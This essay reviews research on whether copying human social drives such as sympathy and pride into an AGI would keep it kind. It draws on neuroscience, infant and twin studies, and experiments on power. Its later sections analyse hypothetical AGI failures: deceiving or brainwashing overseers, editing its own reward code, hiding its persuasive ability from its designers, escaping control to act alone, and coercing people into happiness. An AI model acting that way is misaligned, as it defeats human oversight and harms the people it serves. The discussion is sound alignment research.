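The human hypothalamus is about the size of an almond and lies deep in the brain. An ordinary brain scan averages activity over cubes two or three millimetres wide, each containing a very large number of neurons, so it can't pick out a group of cells like those Wu and Liu studied. Researchers also can't kill such cells in healthy volunteers to test whether the volunteers then neglect their children. A few surgeons have put electrodes into the hypothalamus of patients with extreme, treatment-resistant aggression, and they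 report that stimulation reduced or ended it. These reports describe individual patients, without comparison groups, but they suggest that the human hypothalamus is involved in aggression too.

Much of the argument about people therefore rests on their resemblance to other mammals. All mammals have a hypothalamus and feed their young. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, suggest that human altruism may be an extension of parental care. On this view, parents first evolved to retrieve and comfort their young and share food and shelter with them, and people later came to treat others in some of the same ways.

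Evolution is very unlikely to have removed parental drives from a species whose babies need so much care, so the mouse studies are good evidence that people have *some* innate social drives. They are much weaker evidence for the particular drives that Byrnes wants to copy. Nobody has shown that mice take pleasure in a friend's happiness, and a mouse that cares for pups need not have any idea how the pups feel. The wish for approval is even further from what these experiments measured.

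Brain scans give some support to the idea that people respond to others' feelings by using their own. In one study that Sonne and Gash describe, people decided how much money to give to strangers, knowing only the strangers' social and economic position. They then watched a video of a needle piercing somebody's hand while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Those who had given more to poor strangers scored higher on a questionnaire about concern for others and showed more activity in the area of the cortex that registers touch on one's own skin.

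This resembles the brief empathetic simulation that Byrnes describes. But the scans measured the cortex, and Byrnes thinks nearly everything in the cortex is learned, so the scans can't show which part of the response is innate. People who are used to helping might also have learned to pay closer attention to pain.

### Babies and helpful puppets

Another way to look for innate drives is to test babies, who have had little time to learn. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a puppet trying to climb a steep hill. One character bumped it up the hill and another bumped it down, and the babies could then reach for one of the two characters. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. If the six-month-olds had reached at random, all 12 would have chosen the helper in only about one study in 4,000.

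Other researchers suspected that the babies simply liked bouncing, because the climber had bounced when it reached the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by separating the bouncing from the social cues. She concluded that the babies preferred helpers when the climber looked towards its goal, presumably because this showed what the climber was trying to do.

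The finding has not held up well. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and took detailed advice from Hamlin on how to run the study. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the helper. A study of this size could easily miss a modest preference. Even if six in ten infants preferred helpers, about one in six studies this size would find half or fewer choosing them.

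*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* matters more than the original study because it is much larger. Researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original procedure with more than 500 infants, and about half chose the helper. They concluded that the preference for helpers is weaker than the original study suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

Some psychologists still think that infants can tell helpers from hinderers. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, researchers used a story about a ball instead of the hill and found that infants looked more at the helper. They suggest that the ball story may produce a stronger effect, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. They also found that infants had trouble judging characters who helped only some of the time. These explanations are reasonable, but a baby may look longer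 at somebody for many reasons besides liking them.

The infant studies matter less to the dispute than their fame suggests. If they had confirmed the preference for helpers, it might still have been learned, since a six-month-old has had six months of people helping her. The failure to find it doesn't refute innate drives either, because these can appear long after birth, as puberty in people and fatherhood in male mice show. On Byrnes's account, a child also has to learn a lot about other people's feelings before an innate circuit can respond to them. The failure removes a good argument for the view that babies are born with a working moral sense, but Byrnes's account doesn't rely on that argument.

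### Why some people are kinder than others

Twin studies ask a different question, which is why people differ from each other. Identical twins have nearly the same genes, whereas fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, a simple estimate of how much genes contribute is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

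If scores on a kindness questionnaire have a correlation of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins, the heritability is 0.4. This means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in the scores. Twin studies of personality traits, including concern for others and callousness, commonly give moderate heritability figures, often around a half.

Heritability does not show whether a drive is innate. Nearly everyone has two legs because of their genes, but when people have fewer, the cause is usually an accident or an illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero. The same would be true of a compassion circuit that worked equally well in everybody. Twin studies can help show whether people inherit drives of different strengths, as Byrnes believes, but they can't identify the drives.

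Culture also makes a large difference. Sonne and Gash describe a 1975 study in which researchers observed children aged 3 to 10 in six cultures. They report that all the Kenyan children behaved altruistically, compared with 8 per cent of the American children. The American figure is so low that it must depend on what counted as altruistic, but other studies also found middle-class American children less helpful than Mexican, Hopi and Israeli children. The Kenyan children tended to come from families in which women contributed to the income and children had chores.

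Another study compared two peoples who live in similar rainforests. The Semai of Malaysia cooperate and help each other. The Waorani of the Amazon were warlike, and when in danger they reportedly saved themselves without helping their relatives. Sonne and Gash also cite an estimate that culture influences altruism in whole populations more than ten times as much as genes do.

All of this is compatible with innate drives. A Semai child and a Waorani child might be born with much the same drives and then learn very different lessons about whom to help. Byrnes does not claim that the drives *alone* would make an AGI kind, a claim the comparison would make harder to defend. His formula also includes suitable life experience, and if the estimate is even roughly right, that experience may need as much care as the drives.

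Some researchers have looked for genes responsible for kindness. According to Sonne and Gash, people with certain variants of the receptor genes for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin are more trusting and give more to charity. These results are uncertain, because many similar claims about single genes and behaviour have failed in larger samples. Most personality traits seem to depend on a very large number of genes, each with a tiny effect, and a programmer couldn't work out what to reward in an AI from a list of them.

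### Psychopaths and extreme altruists

Psychopaths matter to both supporters and critics of Byrnes's approach. Criminal psychopaths lack empathy and remorse, lie habitually and repeatedly violate other people's rights, and the pattern can begin as early as age three. Sonne and Gash report estimates that psychopaths make up 16 per cent of male prisoners in the United States, and about 8 per cent of male and 2 per cent of female prisoners in England and Wales. The difference between the countries may be cultural, as Sonne and Gash suggest, or the courts may send different kinds of offenders to prison. Estimates for the general population are usually around 1 per cent.

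Supporters think psychopaths strengthen Byrnes's point that a clever person can lack compassion. Sonne and Gash describe "successful" psychopaths, who range from ruthless con artists to leading statesmen. They are better examples than prisoners, because the usual criteria for criminal psychopathy include impulsiveness and poor planning. Whatever successful psychopaths lack must be more specific than intelligence, which gives researchers a reason to look for it.

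Critics can reply that a psychopath has a human brain and may have had an ordinary childhood, yet his social drives still fail to make him kind. Engineers building an AGI would have a much less complete plan to work from. Sonne and Gash add that some serial killers seem normal enough to escape detection for decades, so years of good behaviour by an AGI would not prove that its motives were good. A society can cope with a few psychopaths because most people aren't like them, but if a company made a million copies of one faulty AGI, every copy would have the same fault.

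Both arguments are good, and they are compatible. The low rate of psychopathy, about 1 person in 100, offers little reassurance because not being a psychopath is a very low standard.

People who give a kidney to a stranger accept surgery and some risk for somebody they may never meet. Sonne and Gash propose a spectrum with psychopaths at one end, extreme altruists at the other and most people in between. They report that the brain's processing of emotion is strongly muted in psychopaths and enhanced in altruists, and that the reward system shapes behaviour in both groups.

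If people inherit a sympathy drive that is stronger in some than in others, one would expect a spectrum like this. But Sonne and Gash offer the curve only as a starting hypothesis. They also think people can move along it, towards selflessness through compassion training or towards selfishness through racial hatred. The differences in the brain might therefore result partly from how people have lived. A single scale may also be too simple, since someone could give a kidney to a stranger and still be unkind to his neighbours.

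The claim that innate drives produce kindness, given an ordinary life, is therefore only roughly true. Most people who grow up in a family and a community care about somebody besides themselves, but the extent of their concern varies enormously. The cases of severely deprived children show that the community helps produce this concern. Nobody can say how much of an ordinary life could be missing before the drives stopped producing kindness, which is what the designers of an AGI would most need to know.

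### What nobody can yet write down

Even the best animal research is a long way from a description that a programmer could use. Kohl and colleagues found that the galanin cells receive direct input from more than 20 brain areas. When mice care for pups, different inputs are active in mothers, fathers and females that have never mated. The researchers know that activating the cells makes a mouse more parental, but not how the cells combine these inputs. A reward function would have to specify that calculation, including what happens when the parent is hungry or frightened.

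Byrnes does propose a calculation with his circuit, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he calls the circuit only a "sketch". He worked it out from general principles of neuroscience and learning algorithms, then checked how well it explained ordinary behaviour. This is a sensible way to find a hypothesis, but a different circuit might also fit those principles and explain that behaviour, and no experiment has yet confirmed this one.

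A working model of human emotions is also missing. The mouse experiments give some idea of what such a model would contain. Liu and colleagues found that the need for company grows for up to five days and then levels off, that being alone is unpleasant, and that gentle touch relieves it. They also found that the isolation cells suppress appetite through a separate connection, which may help explain why isolated mice lose weight. This is a fairly detailed description of something like loneliness, though only in mice of one sex. Nothing comparable exists for guilt, pride or embarrassment, which matter more to Byrnes's plan, and nobody knows how to study these in mice.

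A human connectome, or complete wiring diagram of the brain, could help with some of this. It would show whether people have cells that correspond to the mouse's galanin and isolation cells, and whether signals from faces, voices and touch meet in one place, as Byrnes predicts. Diagrams from several people would be more useful than one, because wiring that was the same in everybody would be more likely to be innate, although people might also learn some of the same things. The human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, so researchers might sensibly start with the hypothalamus and brainstem.

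A wiring diagram alone wouldn't be enough. Biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of a small worm's nervous system since 1986, but they still can't fully predict what the worm will do, even though it has only 302 neurons. Such a diagram also leaves out much of the effect of hormones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, isolated mice sought less company afterwards if researchers had blocked their oxytocin receptors, which someone looking only at the wiring might not have guessed.

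Byrnes's planned study of personality would start from behaviour instead. If people inherit drives of different strengths, their traits should vary together in ways that reflect those drives. Someone who is unusually sensitive to eye contact, for example, might also differ from others in shyness, ambition and fear of embarrassment. Researchers could test such predictions on large numbers of people without waiting for new methods of studying the brain. Comparing twins would be especially useful because it could show whether the same genes affect several of these traits.

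An adult's answers to a questionnaire reflect her upbringing and her opinion of herself as well as her drives, and very different circuits could produce the same pattern of answers. Since Byrnes's circuit already allows for almost any mix of compassion and the wish for approval, he would have to make predictions before seeing the data. Liu and colleagues could go further with mice because they knew which strain needed more company and could then record from the cells responsible. Personality research might identify comparable differences between people, but somebody would still have to find the cells.

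## Whether kindness would last in an AGI far more powerful than people

Even if neuroscientists found the brain cells behind human sympathy and the wish for approval, worked out what they calculate, and enabled engineers to copy these drives faithfully, an AGI would use them in circumstances no person has ever been in. Kind people live among others of roughly equal power, who can praise, shame or imprison them. A superintelligent AGI might have no equals except other AGIs, and it could do things that a kind person can only wish for.

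Byrnes spent four months thinking about how to apply his ideas to AGI, including what might go wrong if someone copied the two drives directly into a powerful AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he works through several possible failures, mostly by arguing both sides, and he has not settled all of them.

### Who the AGI cares about

An agent's moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare it cares about. If an AGI's circle were too narrow, it might care no more about people than most people care about bacteria. If the circle were too wide, the AGI might try to make teddy bears comfortable with resources that would have done some good elsewhere.

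Copying the human detectors for faces, voices and movement would not determine exactly which things an AGI would care about. Byrnes thinks these detectors reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people disagree about flies. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after she reads an essay or her friends start to care, and she can lose interest just as easily. Byrnes has also speculated that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until some time between 1300 and 800 BC. This might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, people with much the same innate detectors have differed widely in what they care about.

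An AGI with human-like sympathy would also share people's motive for ignoring suffering, and it would be far better at finding excuses to do so. It might decide, for example, that human brains are too slow and simple for their pain to matter much. Friends can tell a person who reasons like this that she is being callous, but an AGI might not need to answer anyone's objections.

An AGI might also feel sympathy for too many kinds of things. Byrnes's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the language model LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. An AGI whose sympathy responded to any face or voice could be tempted to create a million animated characters that smiled all day, because that would be much easier than making a million people happy.

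Unlike evolution, engineers can test the detectors on cartoons, masks and unusual voices before releasing the AGI, but they can test only the cases they think of. The future might include human minds running in software, or people who have altered their bodies beyond recognition. Whether the AGI should care about them is partly a moral question, which engineers cannot answer by improving the detectors.

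### Happiness by force

An AGI could care about the right beings and still do terrible things to them. Pure sympathy could lead to the heroin drips that Byrnes imagines or, at a greater extreme, to an AGI that kills everyone and fills the universe with *hedonium*, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes says this is not the worst possible future, but he wants one with friendship, adventure and variety, where people can live an ordinary life if they prefer. He thinks the vast majority of people would agree.

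People feel a weaker version of the same pull. According to *Social drives 1*, sympathy gives us some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, or to rescue someone from a struggle that she finds meaningful. We rarely do either, because the wish for approval usually gives us a stronger motive to respect what the person wants.

Byrnes includes lobotomies among the things that sympathy has pushed people to do. They also show a weakness in the remedy, the wish for approval. Lobotomy was respectable medicine for years, and the neurologist who introduced it shared a Nobel Prize in 1949. A doctor's wish for approval protected patients only if the people he admired objected to the operation. Similarly, it would restrain an AGI only if the AGI admired, and kept admiring, people who object to forced happiness.

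Sympathy has milder faults too. A sympathetic person who pays little attention to others may give them what she would like herself. Strong sympathy for one person can lead her to harm another, or to make the first feel better now but leave him worse off later. People can also exploit her by pretending to be upset. If an AGI helped whenever someone showed distress, people would learn to show more of it. The AGI could ignore distress that it judged insincere, but people use the same judgement as an excuse to overlook real suffering.

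### When nobody can catch it

Byrnes relies on the wish for approval to restrain sympathy, so it matters whether that wish would survive a great difference in power. His pessimistic argument starts from his own experience. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines somebody catching him and feels ashamed, but he imagines this only because it could happen. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody had any chance of detecting, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, the wish for approval produces cooperation among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame each other, but would do nothing to make a superintelligence nice to humans.

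Byrnes's optimistic side asks him to look more closely at the feeling. He worries about someone catching him in a lie even when that person would hardly mind, yet he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. If he only feared disapproval, he should feel the opposite. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and dreads failing at this even in private. The observation is good, but it comes from one man's introspection. He may also care less about the people he annoys than about other readers who admire bluntness.

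*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), another of Byrnes's posts, explains how such pride might work. It starts from a problem that the AI researcher Abram Demski described. An agent that wants a high score from its scoring function has a reason to edit the function. Its designers can prevent this by having the agent judge every plan with its current scoring function, which would give a low score to a plan to tamper with it. An agent that wants a high rating from a person has a similar reason to deceive or brainwash her. The matching solution is to have the person as she is now judge each plan beforehand, because she would reject a plan to brainwash her.

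No human supervisor could review every plan an AGI considers. Even a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and the supervisor would not understand many of the AGI's plans. Byrnes thinks pride does something similar to this review inside a person's head. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex thinks of tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest. Hugh would be pleased with Alex if the trick worked, but when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex, and he probably drops it. Byrnes concedes that Alex may go ahead anyway if he has strong enough reasons.

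The imagined admirer doesn't have to exist. An agent that wants to look good to a cartoon character has no reason to seize power over the character or brainwash it. Byrnes's pessimistic side objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them, and his optimistic side replies that this is very uncommon. In a more ordinary version of the problem, Alex might slowly persuade himself that Hugh would understand why a particular lie was necessary, and nobody would be there to contradict him.

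One reader of the post similarly objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, there is no feedback to correct it. The reader also suggested that the people who do good may do so partly because of their limits, such as limited intelligence. A designer couldn't safely copy these limits, because somebody else would take the design and remove them. Byrnes replied that he was not yet proposing a plan. He thinks that some people act on their self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out, and that if a few brains can do this, he can study how. That is a sound reason for research, but he claims only that some people sometimes act this way, and an AGI would have to do so reliably.

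He also says that this kind of pride develops from a lifetime of real approval. His pessimistic side adds that people's judgment and behavior deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power, so they may need occasional contact with someone who could catch them behaving badly to keep this pride. His optimistic side cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is a debatable example, since his government held opponents without trial, and Byrnes accepts that Lee's power was not absolute. More usefully, the optimist suggests that if people do need this contact, researchers could look for the mechanism responsible and perhaps adjust it in an AGI.

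Another reader asked what would happen if many copies of an AGI came to want each other's approval instead of people's. The copies could catch and shame one another for breaking their norms, so the norms might remain strong. But the norms could drift to suit the copies, and people might have no say in them.

Caution would be a poor substitute for pride, because a ruthless AGI that feared getting caught would wait until it had a plan that was very unlikely to fail. A reader of *Notes* nevertheless defended a form of caution, drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. The reader argued that if an AGI much preferred a small, certain gain to a gamble on a huge one, people could pay it a small amount to cooperate.

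Byrnes answered with a case in which another company's AGI may soon destroy everyone. Suppose the cautious AGI has a 50 per cent chance of taking control and stopping its rival, and failure means disaster. Giving its owners honest advice makes sense only if they are more than 50 per cent likely to accept it. If the AGI instead escapes and deals with the threat alone, what happens to people depends on its other goals.

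### What power does to people

It is hard to tell from history whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power at random. In their first study, they made 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland leaders and let each decide how much money they and some anonymous followers in the same room would receive.

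A leader with one follower started with 220 points, and the follower had 190. The leader could leave these totals unchanged, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers, who split the loss. Some had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 more points and took a total of 180 from the followers.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) used the same method at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the percentage of leaders who enriched themselves at their followers' expense. The Swiss figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

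| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Leaders with more options were more selfish in both studies, but leaders with more followers were more selfish only in the Swiss one. In the later study, leaders with more followers did score lower on a test of principled moral reasoning.

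Neither effect clearly shows that power changed anyone's character. The fourth option offered three times as much extra money, so it was more tempting. It also raised the chance that a random choice would be selfish from one in three to one in two. A leader with three followers took only 20 points from each, which may have felt less mean than taking 60 from one person.

We can learn more about pride from Bendahan and colleagues' second study. They asked students beforehand what a responsible leader should do, and only 3.33 per cent endorsed the selfish option. They told everyone this result and then had 168 leaders make decisions over 15 rounds, giving some of them more power along the way. Leaders with both high power and high testosterone were the most corrupt. Honesty scores on a personality test predicted how selfish leaders were at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect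 of power.

This counts somewhat against the hope that pride in honesty would survive in an AGI. But the game tempted leaders to be greedy, not to lie, and someone can score well on a test of honesty without seeing honesty as central to who she is.

Mead et al. (2018) proposed that narcissism, especially a sense of entitlement, links power to corruption in people with high testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reported that Mead et al. found higher testosterone went with entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. An AGI would have no testosterone, but if power affects people differently depending on their biology, Byrnes's idea of an adjustable setting becomes a little more plausible. The evidence is still thin because Bendahan and colleagues measured their leaders' testosterone but did not change it, so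 something else about those leaders might explain the result.

Anonymity may also matter. Giurge and colleagues excluded 14 leaders whose sessions had too few people to keep the roles secret. When they included these leaders, the effect of having more options was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders who could identify their followers may have behaved better. This would support Byrnes's pessimistic side, but 14 people are far too few to establish it.

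Many other experiments on power ask people to remember being powerful or to play a manager, and participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Giurge and colleagues also describe two findings that complicate the saying that power corrupts. Handgraaf and others found in 2008 that power made people more selfish, but less so towards someone who was completely powerless. Dubois and others found in 2015 that power increased unethical behaviour that benefited oneself and reduced unethical behaviour that benefited others. The first finding is mildly encouraging, since people might be nearly powerless compared with a superintelligence.

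The participants in these experiments were students who wanted money for themselves and had power for a few hours at most. An AGI might want little for itself, and its designers might have left out the drives that make people competitive. Still, the experiments show that ordinary human drives often fail to prevent selfishness when it is easy and anonymous. They also show that people differ, since the Swiss estimates imply that about a fifth of the most powerful leaders turned down the extra money.

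### Two ways to become proud of a virtue

Byrnes concludes that pride can survive an extreme difference in power, but only if it develops in the right way. He illustrates two ways with a man called Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the *person-first* route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He learns about it, enjoys their approval, and eventually feels proud even when alone. On the *desire-first* route, Bob already loves wine, and his pride grows out of that love.

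The person-first route looks simpler for an AGI, because its programmers could choose whom it admired, but the AGI might learn only to make a good impression on that person. Byrnes considers whether programmers could let the AGI discover honest ways of winning approval and then stop it from learning dishonest ones. He doubts this would work because he expects the AGI to learn to seem honest first, so the programmers would have to stop its learning before it had acquired the virtue they wanted.

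Byrnes suggests two explanations for how Bob's love of wine could become pride. In the first, Bob gets excited when he hears somebody talk enthusiastically about wine, and some of that excitement turns into admiration for the speaker. He then wants to be someone such people would admire. In the second, Bob's own pleasure in wine may affect how he imagines others feel when he talks about it, so that talking about wine feels like winning their approval.

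Byrnes used to attribute this second effect to a false belief that other people share our tastes. If so, a clever AGI would soon correct the belief and might lose its pride. He now leans towards explaining the effect by "cross-talk" between thoughts, which would not depend on a mistake and so would be more likely to last in a very intelligent mind. He is unsure which explanation is right and considers the question very important.

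He prefers the desire-first route because he hopes it can turn an AGI's dislike of confusion into pride in telling the truth. An agent's pleasure in understanding something does not depend on whether anyone could catch it lying, so gaining power would not remove that pleasure. But an AGI could enjoy learning the truth and still keep it to itself. It would share the truth only if it also cared what people thought, and unequal power could still weaken that concern.

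Compassion might become a source of pride in the same way. Everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, so people come to admire compassion and want to be compassionate themselves. A young AGI might learn to admire compassion while it still depended on people. A superintelligent one would no longer need their help, so its admiration would have to outlast the original reason for it.

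People are also not very good at judging compassion. *Social drives 1* explains that we judge it mainly by how someone behaves around a person who is suffering. Somebody who helps a little may be condemned for not doing more, while somebody who stays away gets no blame. The helper can escape blame by crying on television and saying she lacks the resources to do more. An AGI that learned what compassion is from people's reactions might take pride in being visibly upset.

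### How strong sympathy could safely be

Even if an AGI took pride in respecting people's wishes, it would also want people to be happy. The desire for people to be happy is consequentialist, while the desire to respect their wishes is virtue-based, since it concerns how the AGI acts now. Byrnes worries that the consequentialist desire will eventually override the other.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the AGI carries out a coercive plan whenever

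strength of sympathy × extra pleasure > aversion to coercion

The highest safe strength is then the aversion divided by the extra pleasure. Suppose the aversion is fixed at 100.

| Best coercive plan the AGI can carry out | Extra pleasure | Highest safe strength |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly medicate one city | 50 | 2 |
| Secretly medicate ten cities | 500 | 0.2 |
| Redesign the brains of everyone in the ten cities | 50,000 | 0.002 |

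Sympathy also has to be strong enough to be useful. If an ordinary act of help gives someone 10 units of pleasure and takes the AGI 1 unit of effort, the AGI will help only if its sympathy is stronger than 0.1. When it can medicate one city, any strength between 0.1 and 2 is both useful and safe. That range shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.2 when it can medicate ten cities, and disappears once it can redesign brains.

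If its programmers choose a strength of 0.15, the AGI will help people, refuse to medicate them, and pass every test the programmers can devise. After it learns how to redesign brains, the same setting gives the coercive plan a value of 7,500, compared with an aversion of 100. Byrnes's argument that some strength between useless and overwhelming should work may therefore be right at one level of technology and wrong at the next.

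The aversion might grow as well. If the AGI objected to coercing each person separately, coercing ten cities would be ten times as bad as coercing one, so the aversion would rise to 1,000 and the highest safe strength would stay at 2. But redesigning brains in the same ten cities would give each person much more pleasure without involving more people, so the aversion would have to grow another hundredfold to keep the highest safe strength at 2. It would probably grow somewhat, since most people find it worse to rebuild someone's brain than to put something in her tea, but it might not grow a hundredfold.

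Bendahan and colleagues' theory suggests that the aversion could even shrink. They assume that leaders feel discomfort when they break a social norm, and that this discomfort lessens as their power increases. Their experiments do not measure the discomfort directly, so the leaders may simply have responded to a larger temptation. If an AGI resembled their model, though, it would become less reluctant to coerce people as its power grew, just as coercion became more useful for acting on its sympathy.

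Programmers could instead put a ceiling on sympathy. If the AGI counted no more than 400 units of extra pleasure from any plan, a strength of 0.2 would always be safe, because 0.2 × 400 is only 80. Human sympathy seems to have a similar ceiling, as nobody feels a million times sadder about a million deaths than about one. But the AGI would then be indifferent to any benefit beyond the ceiling, including benefits people wanted. Its programmers would also have to stop it from splitting a large coercive plan into many small ones and counting each separately.

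The sums also depend on the AGI recognising coercion. Byrnes's pessimistic side imagines an AGI that wants to follow social norms and also wants a universe full of pleasure. It never forces anyone to do anything, but it gradually changes the norms until people accept what they would once have refused. AI safety researchers call a similar problem the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an agent whose plan is forbidden looks for the most similar plan that is still allowed. For example, a restaurant owner who is too proud to press customers to drink might serve saltier nuts to make them thirsty.

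Byrnes's optimistic side replies that pride need not be so short-sighted. The owner would eventually notice what the nuts were for and feel ashamed of them. An AGI that took pride in respecting people could likewise notice that it was slowly changing their judgement, and object.

The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency, because virtue-based desires were supposed to be safe because they did not aim at future results. The optimist suggests that an agent can think of its life as a story, and want both to be cooperative now and to be a force that leads to a good future. The pessimist replies that these aims will sometimes conflict, and that the future may matter less to the AGI than what it is doing now.

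Byrnes thinks that consequentialist desires may win but won't necessarily. This seems right, since many people combine ambition with principles they would not break. But the outcome depends on whether the AGI's idea of disrespect covers slow persuasion as well as force. An AGI could sincerely want to respect people but have no clear answer about what that required, as with the religious fundamentalist in Byrnes's example about helpfulness.

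### Whether the AGI should keep learning what is good

The AGI has to learn from experience what Hugh would approve of, and its designers must decide how long that learning should continue. Byrnes calls the general problem the *visceral reaction updating dilemma*, where visceral reactions are feelings that make a thought seem good or bad before the agent acts on it. The same dilemma applies to the labels that programmers might attach to an AGI's concept of distress.

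Suppose the AGI keeps updating its imagined Hugh to match the real one. At first this corrects mistakes. Later, the AGI becomes skilled enough at flattery to delight Hugh with things he would once have condemned. Each time he is pleased, the AGI learns that he approves of this sort of thing, so its imagined Hugh becomes easier to please and eventually accepts the manipulation it was supposed to prevent.

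If the AGI stops updating its imagined Hugh, flattery can no longer corrupt that image. But the AGI goes on learning about everything else, and it may start to think about copying minds or editing memories, which the real Hugh never discussed. Its old impression of him then gives no clear answer, or one based on concepts the AGI no longer uses. Byrnes's pessimistic side believes this is the deep reason human pride needs occasional contact with real people.

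Byrnes says that he used to go back and forth on this dilemma and the related value drift dilemma, about whether to fix some of the AGI's values permanently. He would reject one approach because it allowed too much change, then reject another because it allowed too little, which made him feel that no good solution could exist. He now considers this a mistake, because humanity would face both dilemmas even if nobody could ever build an AGI. If he has to choose, he would mostly let the AGI's reactions keep updating, just as he would let its values change.

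He also used to loosely associate stopping the updates with making an AGI less ruthless, but he now thinks that, on its own, it produces phobias and an aversion to risk. A person who avoids all dogs after one bite has stopped learning about dogs, but this does not make her kind to them. Kindness requires the reward function to respond to the right thing, such as the belief that somebody else is happy.

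Byrnes's preference for continued updating is reasonable for people because nobody controls everyone who might correct them. A man who wins over his boss with flattery may still hear from his sister that he has become a flatterer. An AGI with enough power could influence everyone who might correct it, so continued updating becomes more dangerous as the AGI's power over people grows.

An AGI's designers might try to let it learn from people while people could still surprise it, and stop updating it once it could reliably predict and produce their approval. The designers would need to know how persuasive it had become, but an AGI that wanted to keep learning how to please people would have a reason to hide this.

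## What working social drives would leave unsolved

Even if engineers could copy the right social drives into an AGI, and it stayed kind however powerful it became, they would still have to give it something like a childhood and then decide what it should do. Other developers might also build AGIs without those drives.

### Twenty years of experience in a week

Byrnes's estimate of how quickly an AGI could grow up begins with hardware. A computer chip can switch about every half a nanosecond, whereas he guesses that most operations in a neuron have a precision of about five milliseconds. That makes the chip roughly ten million times faster. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once, and programmers will probably be worse at dividing up the work. If they are 10,000 times worse, the AGI will still be faster than a brain by a factor of

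10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000

At this speed, the AGI would get through twenty years (about 1,040 weeks) in just over a week. Byrnes has little confidence in the figure for neurons and says the real speed-up could be much lower or even higher.

Talking to people would remove most of this advantage. Suppose the AGI needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, or about 40 minutes a day over a 20-year childhood. People can't talk a thousand times faster, so the conversations would take 30 weeks even if they continued day and night. Programmers would probably have to train the AGI many times before they were satisfied. Ten attempts would take about ten weeks without the conversations and six years with them.

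Copies of the AGI could save some of this time. Ten copies might each talk to a different person for an hour, and the programmers would then merge what the copies learned. Byrnes thinks this could be nearly as good as ten hours in a row, especially if the conversations were about different things. It might work less well for learning about trust, because it takes time to see whether someone keeps a promise.

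Videos avoid the problem because programmers can speed them up and label them in advance, for example by marking which characters deserve admiration. Byrnes suspects that people in rich countries overrate teaching. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that adults in most cultures rarely instruct children directly, and do so mainly to manage their behaviour. A child who watches is still active, since she can guess what will happen next and later practise what she saw.

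This is better evidence about learning to fish or cook than about learning to be kind. The children Lancy describes were watching people who also fed them, comforted them and told them off. An AGI that watched strangers on a screen would have none of this, and Byrnes doesn't think it could do without live contact altogether.

### What the programmers cannot choose

However the programmers arrange this early training, a brain-like AGI will keep learning from a world they don't control. Customers will lie to it, and it will encounter inventions newer than the videos. Byrnes therefore expects its drives to matter more than its early training in the long run, though he allows for exceptions.

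One exception comes from his *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), which is about AIs that choose actions by reinforcement learning or by searching through possible plans. In most systems that learn from reward and plan with a world model, a part of the reward function that has never been active doesn't affect what the agent wants. An agent that could edit its own code might therefore delete that part before it operated. For example, if every training video showed healthy, contented people, the AGI might remove the code that would have made suffering unpleasant to it. Its programmers would have to make sure it encountered some suffering first.

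Ali Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, warns that an AGI could lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour, either gradually as it learns or by deciding to drop them. He would teach it values from the beginning, in stages matched to its abilities, just as a toddler learns not to have tantrums before she is big enough to break much. Developers usually train a language model on huge amounts of data first and teach it to behave well afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

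Early teaching still depends on an AGI having suitable drives, as Yudkowsky argued about upbringing. *Endogenous alignment*, a 2026 essay that endorses Byrnes's research, makes the same point. Minai likewise wants AGIs to have innate features that make them easier to align.

Teaching in stages is also harder when the learner is fast. If an AGI learns a thousand times faster than a child, it will get through the equivalent of a child's first three years in about 26 hours. Its teachers could pause it after each stage to check what it had learned, but this would bring back some of the delay that the videos were supposed to avoid.

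### Adviser, protector or assistant

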